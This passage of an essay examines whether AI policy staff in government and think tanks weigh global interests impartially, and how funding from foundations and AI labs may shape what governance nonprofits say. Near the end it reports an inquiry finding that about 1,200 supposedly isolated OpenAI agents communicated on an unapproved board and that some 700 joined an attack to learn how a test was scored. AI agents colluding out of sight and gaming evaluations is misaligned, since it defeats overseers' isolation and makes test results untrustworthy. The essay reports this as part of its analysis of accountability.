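The speed limits in Amodei's proposed legislation could provide a clearer test. A limit on how fast AI may improve itself hurts the leading lab most and can help the labs behind it catch up. If Anthropic is ahead when Congress considers such a limit, and still supports it without asking for an exemption, profit will be a poor explanation. If Anthropic is behind, it will give up little by supporting the limit.

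## Why people in think tanks and government may weigh the world as a whole

A think tank researcher gives up nothing by backing a limit on AI progress, because she has no product to delay, whereas Anthropic would give something up if it backed the same limit while it was ahead. This is the simplest reason to expect people in think tanks and government to judge AI policy more evenly than companies do.

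Expecting these people to weigh the world as a whole assumes both domestic impartiality, which means favouring no group at home, and global impartiality, which means counting foreigners as much as compatriots. For officials, the domestic claim is much easier to defend because such impartiality is part of their job. US federal ethics rules require employees to act impartially and not to favour any private organisation or individual, but no rule requires them to treat Canadians as they treat Americans. Researchers outside government don't have an official's duty to one country, although they often have to persuade people who do.

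Global impartiality is also a matter of degree. Let w be the weight that someone puts on a foreigner's interests when a compatriot's count as 1, so that w is 0 for a strict nationalist and 1 for a globally impartial person. Most people are presumably somewhere in between, and they may reach the same verdict as a globally impartial person even if their w isn't close to 1.

### Low stakes and strong missions

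In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky ask why people vote against their own financial interests. Suppose a ballot measure would cost a voter $1,000, and her vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding it. Voting for the measure costs her a hundredth of a cent in expectation, so she can afford to vote for whatever expresses her values. A policy analyst's advice may matter far more than one vote, but her position is similar because her salary is usually the same whether a policy favors shareholders or truck drivers.

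But a voter who gives up almost nothing by being generous also gives up almost nothing by being prejudiced, spiteful or badly informed. An analyst whose favourite bill turns out to be harmful may never face any consequences, and if the harm takes ten years to appear, she may never hear of it. Having no financial stake makes it easier for her to be fair if she already wants to be.

People who want to be fair may be more likely to take such jobs. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, study organisations such as public bureaucracies and nonprofits, whose staff often believe in the organisation's mission. The simplest version of their model makes a worker's effort depend on a sum:

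effort = b + θ

Here b is the bonus she gets if a project succeeds, and θ is how much she values success for its own sake. A believer with a θ of 0.5 and no bonus works as hard as an indifferent colleague with a bonus of 0.5. An organisation that hires believers can therefore do without large bonuses, which might tempt staff to chase whatever the bonus rewards.

But θ measures how much a worker cares about the mission, and the mission may be narrow. An institute set up to keep America ahead in AI would attract devoted staff in the same way. Besley and Ghatak also point out that matching staff to a mission can make an organization more resistant to change. When the American and British AI institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, employees who had joined because of safety had reason to keep working on it. A minister elected to change the mission may consider that obstruction, though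 people who think the old mission was right will consider it integrity.

Research on *public service motivation* has the same ambiguity. James Perry and Lois Wise introduced the concept in 1990 and defined it as a disposition to respond to motives found mainly or only in public institutions. They distinguished rational motives, such as the excitement of making policy, from a sense of duty and from emotional attachment. Emotional attachment included the "patriotism of benevolence", other scholars' term for a love of everyone within the country's political boundaries. Someone could feel this love strongly and still have a w close to 0.

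### Rules and wide constituencies

Professional rules require officials to be impartial whatever their personal feelings. Britain's Civil Service Code requires officials to judge each case on its merits and to serve governments of different parties equally well. US law generally makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a decision in which they have a financial interest. An official who owned shares in a frontier lab would normally have to sell them or stay out of decisions about the lab.

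These rules work best on things an inspector can check, such as shareholdings and party activity, but nobody can inspect an official's w. The rules may even work against global impartiality, because an official who is neutral between parties has to help whichever government is in office. If that government wants to win a race, her duty is to help it win. Think tanks have their own standards for research and disclosure, but these vary a lot, and some think tanks openly exist to promote a political outlook.

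Mancur Olson offered an explanation that needs neither kindness nor rules. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he compared narrow interest groups with "encompassing" organisations, whose members make up a large part of society. Suppose a group can win a gain G for its members through a policy that costs society L, and its members bear a share f of that cost. If the group looks only to its members, it will pursue the policy when

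G > f × L

A group with 1% of the nation's income will pursue its own gain until society loses $100 for every dollar the group gains. A union federation that covers a third of the economy will stop at $3, because its own members bear about a third of the loss. A government that represents everyone in the country should stop at $1.

Olson's inequality supports impartiality among a country's own citizens quite well, because a national government is an encompassing organisation at home. Applied to the whole world, it counts against impartiality, because the same government is then a narrow interest group. If a harm falls equally on everyone alive, Americans bear only about 4% of it, so a US government that counts only its citizens would accept up to $25 of harm worldwide for each dollar gained at home.

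The inequality also assumes that leaders act for their members. A minister doesn't personally bear the country's losses, so she has an encompassing interest only if voters or colleagues hold her accountable for them. Most think tanks don't represent a group of members, so Olson's reasoning gives them no reason to care about the world as a whole. International bodies cover more people, but governments control most of these bodies, and each government mainly answers for its own share of those people.

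### Experts who share methods across borders

Officials and researchers also belong to professions, and many professions cross borders. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise on a subject that matters to policy. Ahmed and colleagues later applied the term to AI safety. In Haas's account, members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a set of problems they want policy to solve. When governments are uncertain about a technical problem, they ask these experts for advice, and experts in different countries may recommend the same thing.

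Haas had studied the agreement to clean up the Mediterranean, which coastal states began negotiating in the 1970s. Algeria's government had suspected that environmental rules would hold back poor countries' development, but it became more supportive after ecologists and marine scientists gained influence inside it. Those scientists still worked for Algeria, but their field had taught them to see the sea as one system, which a country can't clean by itself.

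The main historical precedent for AI governance is nuclear arms control. Emanuel Adler, writing in the same 1992 collection as Haas, traced the idea of arms control to American scientists and strategists at places such as RAND, Harvard and MIT in the late 1950s. They argued that enemies could cooperate to make war less likely while remaining enemies. They also concluded that missile defences could be dangerous. If one country built them, its rival would build more missiles to get through. In a crisis, the defended country might also be tempted to strike first, hoping to stop whatever missiles its rival had left.

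Members of the group advised the Kennedy administration, and the idea reached Soviet scientists and officials through unofficial meetings and formal negotiations. Persuading the Soviet leadership took years. At a summit in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected limits on missile defence because he saw nothing wrong with weapons that protect people. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

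Adler's case shows that shared analysis can help rivals agree, but it is weaker evidence that experts come to weigh the world as a whole. By his own account, the community began as a national one, and it argued that arms control would make Americans safer. Some of the same strategists also advised on how to fight a nuclear war. Other reasons for the treaty were that missile defences were expensive and that many people doubted they would work. The agreement that accompanied it froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and both countries went on to put several warheads on each missile.

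Experts had less success in 1946. Dafoe's essay for the Future of Humanity Institute describes the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which he considers the most serious plan of that period for international control of nuclear weapons. He credits scientists such as Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer with making it possible. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, nearly stopped it, and the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concludes that experts need trusted access to decision-makers as well as good ideas. In both periods, the experts' influence depended on politicians who had other concerns.

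Charbel-Raphael, who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), gives a small example from AI in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026). He writes that a UNESCO working group had drafted a report on red lines for AI that covered how people use AI but not how AI systems themselves behave, and that largely left out the risk of losing control of them. CeSIA objected and wrote the missing section, which the working group accepted. This is an advocate's account of his own success, and a UNESCO report is not binding, but the example shows a researcher from one country working on a document meant for all countries, as Haas would predict.

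Sharing methods can also mean sharing mistakes, for example if every country's advisers learned to measure AI risk from the same few papers.

### Officials with agendas of their own

The economist William Niskanen gave the classic argument against trusting officials' good intentions in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed the head of a public agency wants a larger budget, because staff, status and influence grow with it. The agency knows what its work costs, while the legislature that pays for it mostly doesn't. So the agency can keep asking for more money until the total benefit of its work barely covers the total cost.

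Take an institute that tests AI models, with illustrative numbers. The first test is worth $10m to the public, each further test is worth $0.1m less than the one before, and every test costs $2m. In millions of dollars, q tests bring roughly

benefit = 10q − 0.05q²

cost = 2q

The public gains most at 80 tests, where the benefit exceeds the cost by $320m. A budget-seeking director would ask for 160 tests, at which point the benefit and the cost are both $320m and the public gains nothing from the institute. In this model, where each extra test is worth less than the last by a fixed amount, the agency always does exactly twice as much as it should.

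Niskanen's model overstates agencies' power, because legislatures can order audits and compare an agency's costs with those of others. Public salaries also rise only weakly with budgets, and Niskanen later accepted that officials care more about the spare money they can spend as they like than about the total budget. But his main worry still applies, because a testing institute's director has a reason to find testing valuable even if her pay doesn't depend on which company wins.

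Another economist, Canice Prendergast, argues in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007) that agencies should often want biased staff, because bias makes people work hard when bonuses can't. Perhaps a social worker should care more about her clients than the average taxpayer does, and a tax inspector should be more suspicious. But people choose their own jobs, and a job with power over others attracts both those who most want to help them and those who most want to be hard on them. Unless the agency can tell these applicants apart, it will hire some of each.

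If he is right, an AI testing institute may attract people who are unusually frightened of AI or unusually excited about it. People with average views have less reason to apply. The two groups might balance each other in a large institute, but a minister often hears from only one or two of its members.

An official's next job can also affect how she treats companies. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners, many of whom later work for firms whose applications they have judged. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that went on to hire them, and much of this leniency extended to other likely employers. An official who assesses frontier labs may face a stronger temptation, because there are only a few of them and they pay well. But a plan to join a lab doesn't always make her lenient, because she might impress a future employer by being demanding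 and expert.

Advisers also face pressure to fit in. Charbel-Raphael divides advocates into outsiders, who speak through the press and open letters, and insiders, who advise officials in private. Insiders choose their words carefully and help officials with subjects that aren't their main concern, hoping the officials will later trust them on the one that is. About 70% of CeSIA's work is private letters and memos. He thinks the insider approach gets results but warns that an adviser who never says what she believes becomes a sycophant.

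He also takes seriously an objection from Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs legislators. Insiders may count it as a success when an official document uses their wording, but officials mostly adopt wording they already found acceptable. An adviser who judges her work this way can gradually adopt the government's view while thinking she is changing it. In a national ministry, adopting that view probably means giving less weight to foreigners.

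### Who wants to work for the public

These arguments disagree about what kind of person seeks public work, and experiments can partly test that. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, start from a simple inequality. A graduate prefers a government job if

k + g(P, C) > f(A)

The government wage k doesn't depend on ability, while the private wage f(A) rises with ability A. The term g is whatever else she gets from a government job, either from serving the public (P) or from corruption (C). The inequality doesn't determine whether public jobs will attract people who want to serve the public or corrupt people, because that depends on which group gets more out of the job.

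In 2012 Hanna and Wang asked 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results. Higher numbers paid more. No one could prove that a particular student had lied, but about a third reported totals that an honest person would reach at most 1% of the time. Students whose totals were one standard deviation higher were 4.2 percentage points more likely to prefer a government job. Students who kept more of a 50-rupee sum that they could have given to charity were also more likely to prefer a government job.

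To check whether behaviour in the dice game was related to real corruption, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses in the same state, paying them in sweets because they couldn't pay officials in cash. Inspectors had already been making surprise visits to the nurses' health centres. Nurses who reported above-median totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent when they were supposed to be at work. Their scores were unrelated to whether the doctors at the same centres turned up, so the result doesn't simply reflect badly run centres.

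Denmark gave the opposite result. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Each student thought of a number, watched a die roll on screen and then reported what the guess had been, 40 times in all. An honest student guesses right one time in six, so if Y is the number of correct guesses reported, an estimate of how often the student cheats is

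cheat rate = 6/5 × (Y/40 − 1/6)

Someone who reports 20 correct guesses has an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two of eight careers cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the other students.

Students who gave more of a small gift to charity were more honest and keener on public service. Students who cared most about pay were less honest and preferred the private sector. Generosity and concern for pay together explained about 30% of the link between honesty and career choice. When the students chose between public and private jobs at various hypothetical wages, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones.

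Together, the two studies suggest that the type of person public jobs attract varies by country. India had more opportunities for corruption, while Denmark had very little, and its government jobs paid less than business jobs. But the countries differ in many other ways, so two studies can't show which difference mattered. Both also relied on students' stated job preferences and didn't observe who got the jobs.

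AI policy looks more like the Danish case in one respect, because people with technical skills can usually earn far more at a lab. Suppose an engineer turns down $1m a year from a lab for a government post that pays $150,000 (illustrative figures). She must value something else about the post at $850,000 a year or more. That could be the chance to protect people, but it could also be power, or experience that will get her a better offer from a lab in three years. The last of these is closer to the Indian case.

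If low pay keeps out selfish people, governments might worry that offering careers good enough to attract talent will also attract selfish people. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, tested this worry when Zambia was recruiting community health workers in 2010. They randomly divided 48 districts into two groups. Posters in one group advertised the chance to rise to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer, and those in the other advertised the chance to serve the community. Everyone hired then trained together and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences in performance would come from who had applied.

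The researchers questioned 1,585 applicants. Those who had seen the career posters had better exam results. They also scored slightly lower on caring about the community, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.24). The selection panels mostly chose able candidates, and among the most able, those who had seen the career posters cared as much as those who hadn't. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that a talented applicant could do well elsewhere, so if she still applies, she probably cares about the work.

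The people hired through the career posters made 29% more home visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, the share of underweight young children fell by 25% relative to the other areas. This is consistent with the Danish result, because Barfort and colleagues studied who would be attracted, while the Zambian panels also chose among the people who applied. An AI institute that selects carefully may therefore be able to offer better careers without having to accept more selfish staff.

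None of this evidence measures global impartiality. The Zambian study scored applicants partly on whether they planned to stay in their community and how much they saw its interests as overlapping with their own. A globally impartial person might do badly on both. Honesty in reporting dice rolls doesn't show how much someone cares about foreigners either, because an honest nationalist and an honest cosmopolitan would both report their true rolls.

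### What is known about AI policy staff

We lack the most direct evidence, which would be a survey asking AI policy staff in governments and think tanks how much a foreigner's life should count compared with a compatriot's. The claim that they weigh the world as a whole therefore rests on reasoning, studies of other professions and what a few insiders say.

Tantum Collins worked at DeepMind and then on AI policy in the Biden White House. In *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said officials were paying much more attention to AI risks than before and fitting the most serious ones into their existing work on cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he said people in the White House didn't rank problems as Open Philanthropy did, and that officials whose work reduced catastrophic risk might not describe it as an effective altruist would.

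His account fits domestic impartiality better than global impartiality, since officials who treat AI as a national security problem mainly ask how to protect their own country. It is also one person's view. He said he had seen only a sliver of a large government, and the administration he served has since left office. Think tank researchers may be different, because they have more freedom to choose their audience and subject, and some donors look for people who care about risks to the whole world. Nobody has counted how many think tank researchers are globally impartial.

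### A lead for one country and more risk for everyone

Suppose a government considers exempting its labs from safety tests to keep them ahead of foreign rivals. In this illustrative example, the lead is worth $5bn to the home country, including $2bn to its top lab. Foreign companies lose $2bn, so the world gains only $3bn. Dropping the tests raises the chance of a $10tn global disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The home country would bear a quarter of the damage, and the lab can't lose more than the $0.4tn it is worth.

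| Adviser | Gain counted | Expected loss counted | Advice | Extra risk at which the advice would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company lobbyist | $2bn | $0.4bn | Drop the tests | 0.5 points |
| Loyal official | $5bn | $2.5bn | Drop the tests | 0.2 points |
| Globally impartial researcher | $3bn | $10bn | Keep the tests | 0.03 points |

The loyal official agrees with the lobbyist here, but she would change her mind if the extra risk were above 0.2 points, and the lobbyist only if it were above 0.5. She is therefore more cautious than the lobbyist, but still much less cautious than the researcher.

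She wouldn't need to become globally impartial to agree with the researcher. The policy brings her country a net $2.5bn and costs foreigners a net $9.5bn. She should oppose it if

w × $9.5bn > $2.5bn

which holds when w is a little over a quarter. So an official can favour her compatriots almost four to one and still reject the policy. This makes the claim about think tanks and government more plausible than it would be if it required strict global impartiality. People who give foreigners some real weight will often reach the globally impartial verdict, at least when most of the harm falls abroad.

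The researcher will still probably talk about the national interest when she meets the official. One reason is that keeping the tests may be in the national interest. Suppose a rival government responds by dropping its own tests. The total increase in risk doubles to 0.2 points, and the home country's lead shrinks and is worth only $3bn. The country now expects to lose $5bn from the extra risk, so dropping the tests leaves it $2bn worse off. An official who cares only about the country should therefore keep them. If the lab's gain fell to $1bn, it would still come out $0.2bn ahead, so its lobbyist wouldn't change sides. American strategists argued similarly against missile defence, which would have been less useful to America once the Soviet Union had responded with more missiles.

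Another reason to appeal to a country's own interests is that officials listen to such arguments. Collins suggests telling people who worry about China that leading in AI safety would bring their country scientific prestige and a reputation for reliable products. He admits that this is a little demeaning and warns against taking it too far. Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI, sets a firmer limit in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. She recommends only policies that genuinely both reduce AI risks and serve a government's other goals, such as preparing for AI-powered cyberattacks and helping the government monitor new AI capabilities better. In the test case, the researcher could propose that the government pay for faster tests, which would preserve much of the lead without the extra danger.

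All three advisers might therefore say the same things to the minister. The lobbyist would also talk about national leadership, because a $2bn gain for the company's shareholders would persuade few ministers. So what advisers say about the national interest is poor evidence of whose interests they have in mind.

If the rival doesn't respond and the extra risk really is 0.1 points, dropping the tests would benefit the researcher's country but harm the world, which gives her a motive to lie. She can admit this and ask the official to give foreigners some weight, though she may lose the argument. Or she can claim that the extra risk is 0.25 points, which would make keeping the tests seem best for her country. She would gain no money from the lie, and she might believe that it would make billions of people safer. An official advised by someone with global concerns should therefore check the risk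 estimate especially carefully when it is only just high enough to justify the tests on national grounds.

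## Does the source of money change what nonprofits say?

Many nonprofits that work on AI governance depend on grants, and this money could influence what they say in several ways. Donors may choose groups that already agree with them (*selection*), or groups may change what they say to please donors (*adjustment*). Funding can also leave *gaps*, which are questions that nobody studies because no donor cares about them.

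### Why selection looks like adjustment

In a hypothetical group of 100 think tanks, half favour a licensing law for AI. A donor who also favours the law gives money to 20 of them.

| What happens | Funded groups in favour | Other groups in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: the donor picks 20 supporters | 20 of 20 | 30 of 80 |
| Adjustment: the donor picks 20 at random, and the 10 opponents among them switch | 20 of 20 | 40 of 80 |

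Every funded group supports the law and at most half of the others do, whether the donor chose groups that already supported it or the grants changed their positions. A survey taken after the grants therefore can't show which happened.

A researcher can do better by following the same groups over time. Under selection, no group changes its position after the grant, while under adjustment ten do. But this method also gives the wrong answer if the donor waits until a group has changed its position on its own and then funds it.

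Selecting which groups to fund can still change the debate. If a grant lets each chosen group publish three reports a year instead of one, supporters of the law publish 90 reports and opponents 50, although nobody has changed their mind. Gaps in what nonprofits publish don't show up in either comparison, because an unwritten report has no position to record.

### Company foundations and US regulators

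The best evidence comes from outside AI. Before finalizing most rules, US agencies must publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from large American companies' charitable foundations. The sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits.

In a typical year, only 0.175% of possible pairs of a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule. If the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before, the chance rose by 0.133 percentage points, or 76%. This estimate compares each pair with itself in other years, so a lasting shared interest in a subject such as medicine can't explain the increase. Also allowing for years in which a company or nonprofit was unusually active lowers the increase to 46%. Grants made in the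 year after a comment didn't predict joint commenting.

They then compared the texts. Software turned each comment into a list of numbers that summarised its vocabulary, and the similarity of two comments a and b was

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is higher when they use a more similar mix of words. After a grant, the nonprofit's comments were closer to the company's by 6.1% of a standard deviation, again comparing each pair with itself. This is a small change, and the statistics only just separate it from chance.

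Similar words can express opposite opinions, so the researchers also measured how negative each comment was. Grants had no consistent relationship with whether a company and a nonprofit had the same tone. This counts against the idea that companies were funding opponents who happened to use their vocabulary, but it also gives no sign that grants brought the two closer in attitude. The study is therefore more convincing about which rules nonprofits comment on than about whether they change their positions.

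Regulators seemed to pay more attention to companies whose recent grantees had also commented. The agency's published discussion of the final rule was 0.16 standard deviations more similar to such a company's comment. Agencies that usually name commenters also cited these companies about a third more often. But an agency can discuss an argument at length and still reject it, so neither measure shows that the rule itself changed.

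Bertrand and colleagues call the two main explanations, adjustment and selection, "comments-for-sale" and "comments facilitation". They doubt that selection explains everything, because a company would have to time its grants to when a nonprofit happened to agree with it. But they note that large companies keep staff in Washington who watch agencies every day and might manage this timing. Like adjustment, selection can mislead regulators who take a nonprofit's comment as independent support and don't know that the company paid for the group's work.

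Internal documents and later admissions show both mechanisms. In a case of adjustment, a Florida power company doubled its donations to the state branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, while pressing regulators to restrict rooftop solar power. The branch then filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material, and its director later said the money had depended on that support. In a case of selection, the oil company Mobil wrote in a 1994 budget document that a marine research station in Bermuda deserved $15,000 partly because its findings generally supported the industry. The scientist may never have changed what they wrote to suit Mobil.

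*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by much of the same team, looked at donors' motives. It found that company foundations gave more to charities in a legislator's district when the legislator sat on committees that mattered to the company. When the legislator left Congress, the giving fell and later recovered. Nonprofits with a politician on the board were more than four times as likely to get a grant as similar nonprofits without one.

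To estimate how much corporate charity is political, they compared it with companies' campaign contributions, which they assumed were entirely political. A 1% increase in the number of a company's issues that a legislator's committees covered went with a 0.637% increase in campaign contributions and a 0.040% increase in charity. Hence

political share of charity = 0.040 / 0.637 ≈ 6.3%

Corporations gave $18bn to charity in 2014, so a politically motivated share of 6.3% would be about $1.13bn, or 2.5 times what companies' political committees gave to candidates. The estimate depends on a legislator's committee seat increasing the value of charitable gifts and campaign contributions by the same proportion. If the seat increases the value of campaign contributions by twice as much, the share doubles to 12.6%. Even then, nearly nine tenths of corporate charity would have other motives.

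These findings don't transfer directly to AI philanthropy. Researchers can compare a company's commercial position with its grantees' comments, but a foundation such as Coefficient Giving sells nothing and wants policy research for its own sake. Bertrand and colleagues also found signs that grants have less effect on whether research and policy nonprofits comment, though that result was marginal at best.

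### Think tanks and AI rulemaking

Research on think tanks has mostly documented where their money comes from. *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), by Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, examined 50 leading American foreign policy think tanks. It found that foreign governments had given them more than $110m over five years, and that more than a third disclosed no donors. The Quincy Institute is itself a think tank that campaigns for a less military foreign policy, so it has a stake in the subject. Even a complete list of donors can't show what a think tank would have written without their money.

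A study from November 2026 describes what different groups contribute to AI rulemaking. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then used language models to extract every source that the comments cited. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. Relative to that, and holding length constant, the numbers were:

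| Commenter | Citations compared with business |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times as many |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times as many |
| Individuals | 0.62 times as many |

These comments don't fit the common fear among critics of industry that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that only companies can produce, although companies may do this in private meetings. Businesses didn't stand out for citing their own work either. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and civil society groups were the largest category among them, with 13.

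The citation counts don't measure honesty, because a long list of citations may be one-sided. Tran and colleagues also sorted commenters by type, not by funder, so a civil society group that depends on a lab's money counts the same as one that refuses it. Combining their collection with grant records and repeating the *Hall of Mirrors* test for AI would address the question much more directly.

### Relying on a few funders

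Coefficient Giving supports some groups on a scale that other donors would struggle to match. Its latest funding for Redwood Research is about as much per year as Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave all its grantees in 2025. Coefficient's new three-year grant to Epoch AI is more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years. It also encourages its strongest grantees to propose bigger plans and pay higher salaries. This may well be the best way to get more research done, but a group that has expanded on one donor's money has more to lose by offending that donor.

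Grantees are probably more hesitant to criticise their funder and its priorities than the labs or the government. In December 2021 the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a critique of how scholars study existential risk. Cremer wrote that senior colleagues had privately warned them that they could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised central figures in effective altruism. She and Kemp published anyway, and the warning doesn't show that a funder would have punished them. But fear alone can keep people quiet, and unpublished criticism is hard for researchers to count.

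Gaps in what nonprofits study are easier to document than changes in their opinions. In 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, withdrew from several small causes, including research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration. Researchers in that field lost their largest potential funder, though the decision didn't require anyone to change an opinion. Longview Philanthropy and other donors, who had money of their own, later opened a call for research on digital sentience.

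### Money from the labs' own shares

Most of Coefficient's money so far has come from Facebook shares. Much of the next wave of funding will come from shares in the labs that AI governance groups study.

Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) put the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130bn in March 2026. The foundation has pledged $25bn for health and "AI resilience", which covers model safety, young users and biological threats. It planned to give at least $1bn in 2026, after paying out $7.6m in 2024.

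Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the resilience programme, and a former OpenAI vice president heads the civil society programme. So people from the lab will help decide which outsiders get money to study the dangers of AI. Other grants have little to do with policy. In October the foundation gave $50m to 163 local nonprofits. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says the nonprofits may spend the money without restrictions and needn't use any particular AI product.

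Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112bn at the listing price, which valued the company at $1.5tn. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, and that more than 60 current and former staff have promised at least 10% of their income.

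Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Companies can also influence when employees donate. OpenAI's staff waited 18 months longer than expected before they could donate shares again in November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

Berger's projection of about $40bn a year in new giving is based on these fortunes. He made it before Anthropic listed, and he said in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that it depended on both companies' listings. The projection repeats an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the assets at $370bn. Such figures can change quickly with share prices. Within days of the listing on 19 November, Anthropic's value fell to a little over $1tn, which would have cut the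 founders' pledge to roughly $75bn. The shares then rose by half in eight days.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares crash, the budget for scrutinising AI will shrink just when scrutiny is most needed. That would be true if the crash followed an accident, but if shares fell because AI had turned out to be less capable than investors hoped, less scrutiny might be needed.

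The conflict of interest comes more from the risk of annoying donors than from the risk of lowering the share price. Suppose a nonprofit gets $20m a year from Anthropic's founders and publishes a report that lowers the company's value by 1%, or $15bn. If the founders cut all their grants in proportion, the nonprofit loses $200,000, but if the report annoys them, they could withdraw the whole $20m.

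Giving the money away doesn't remove the donor's conflict either. That 1% fall takes about $1.1bn from the founders' pledge. At $5,000 per life, that money could have saved around 220,000 people. So even a founder who plans to keep nothing has an unselfish reason to want the share price to stay high. She should welcome the report if it prevents more harm than the lost money would have, but she would be making that judgment about her own company.

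### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, TNW reports.

Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient, which had given it $36.6m the previous November for research on controlling AI systems and on models that fake good behaviour. Coefficient made that grant eight months before the breach, so it wasn't a fee for this inquiry. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although they have given it free access and computing credits. Much of its money has come from philanthropy, including about $17m in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors.

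METR published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

These findings embarrassed OpenAI, so the inquiry doesn't look like an attempt to please its host. A suspicious reader could suggest that Coefficient is close to OpenAI's rival Anthropic and wouldn't mind embarrassing OpenAI, though Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The published findings can be explained without any bias toward Anthropic, since Hugging Face had itself detected the attack and OpenAI published its own report on the same day.

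Access is a bigger limitation than money here. OpenAI decided whom to invite, whereas an air accident investigator has legal power to examine the wreckage and question the crew. An investigator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be tactful, whoever pays her salary. The field is also small. Two weeks after the findings came out, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began, had joined its board.

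### Institutes that labs pay directly

Some researchers get money directly from a lab rather than through a foundation. OpenAI runs a fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027 for outside AI safety researchers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) says fellows receive a stipend, computing power and mentoring from OpenAI staff, but no access to its internal systems. They can do useful general research, but they are poorly placed to check what OpenAI does internally.

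OpenAI also gave $7.5m to the Alignment Project, a research fund that Britain's AI Security Institute created. The fund chooses projects through its existing process, and OpenAI says it has no influence on that process, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. This protects researchers more than the fellowship does, because OpenAI doesn't pick them. But OpenAI's money makes up more than a fifth of the fund, and the institute that runs the fund also tests OpenAI's models.

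The best-known dispute over a technology company's funding of a think tank involved Google and New America, in Washington. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran a New America programme on monopolies, praised the European Union for fining Google. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, its former chief executive, had given New America more than $21m since 1999. Within months, New America parted with Lynn and his team. Its president said she dismissed him for failing to work openly with colleagues, and both she and Google denied that Google was behind it. Funding from other donors allowed Lynn's team to form a separate institute and continue criticising Google.

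### What would make nonprofits more independent

Having several funders would help people like Lynn. If each funder has an independent 30% chance of supporting an unpopular project, the chance that at least one of n funders does so is

1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ

which is 30% for one funder, 66% for three and 83% for five. The funders have to judge independently, though. Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation compare notes, and the foundation hired its head of life sciences from Coefficient. If every funder follows the same advice, five are no better than one. If all of them hold AI shares, they will also become poorer at the same time.

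Long, unrestricted grants make nonprofits less tempted to adjust what they say to suit donors. A group with five years of secure funding can publish something its donor dislikes and still pay its staff, at least until renewal approaches. It can also study questions the donor never thought of. But the donor may have chosen the group for its opinions.

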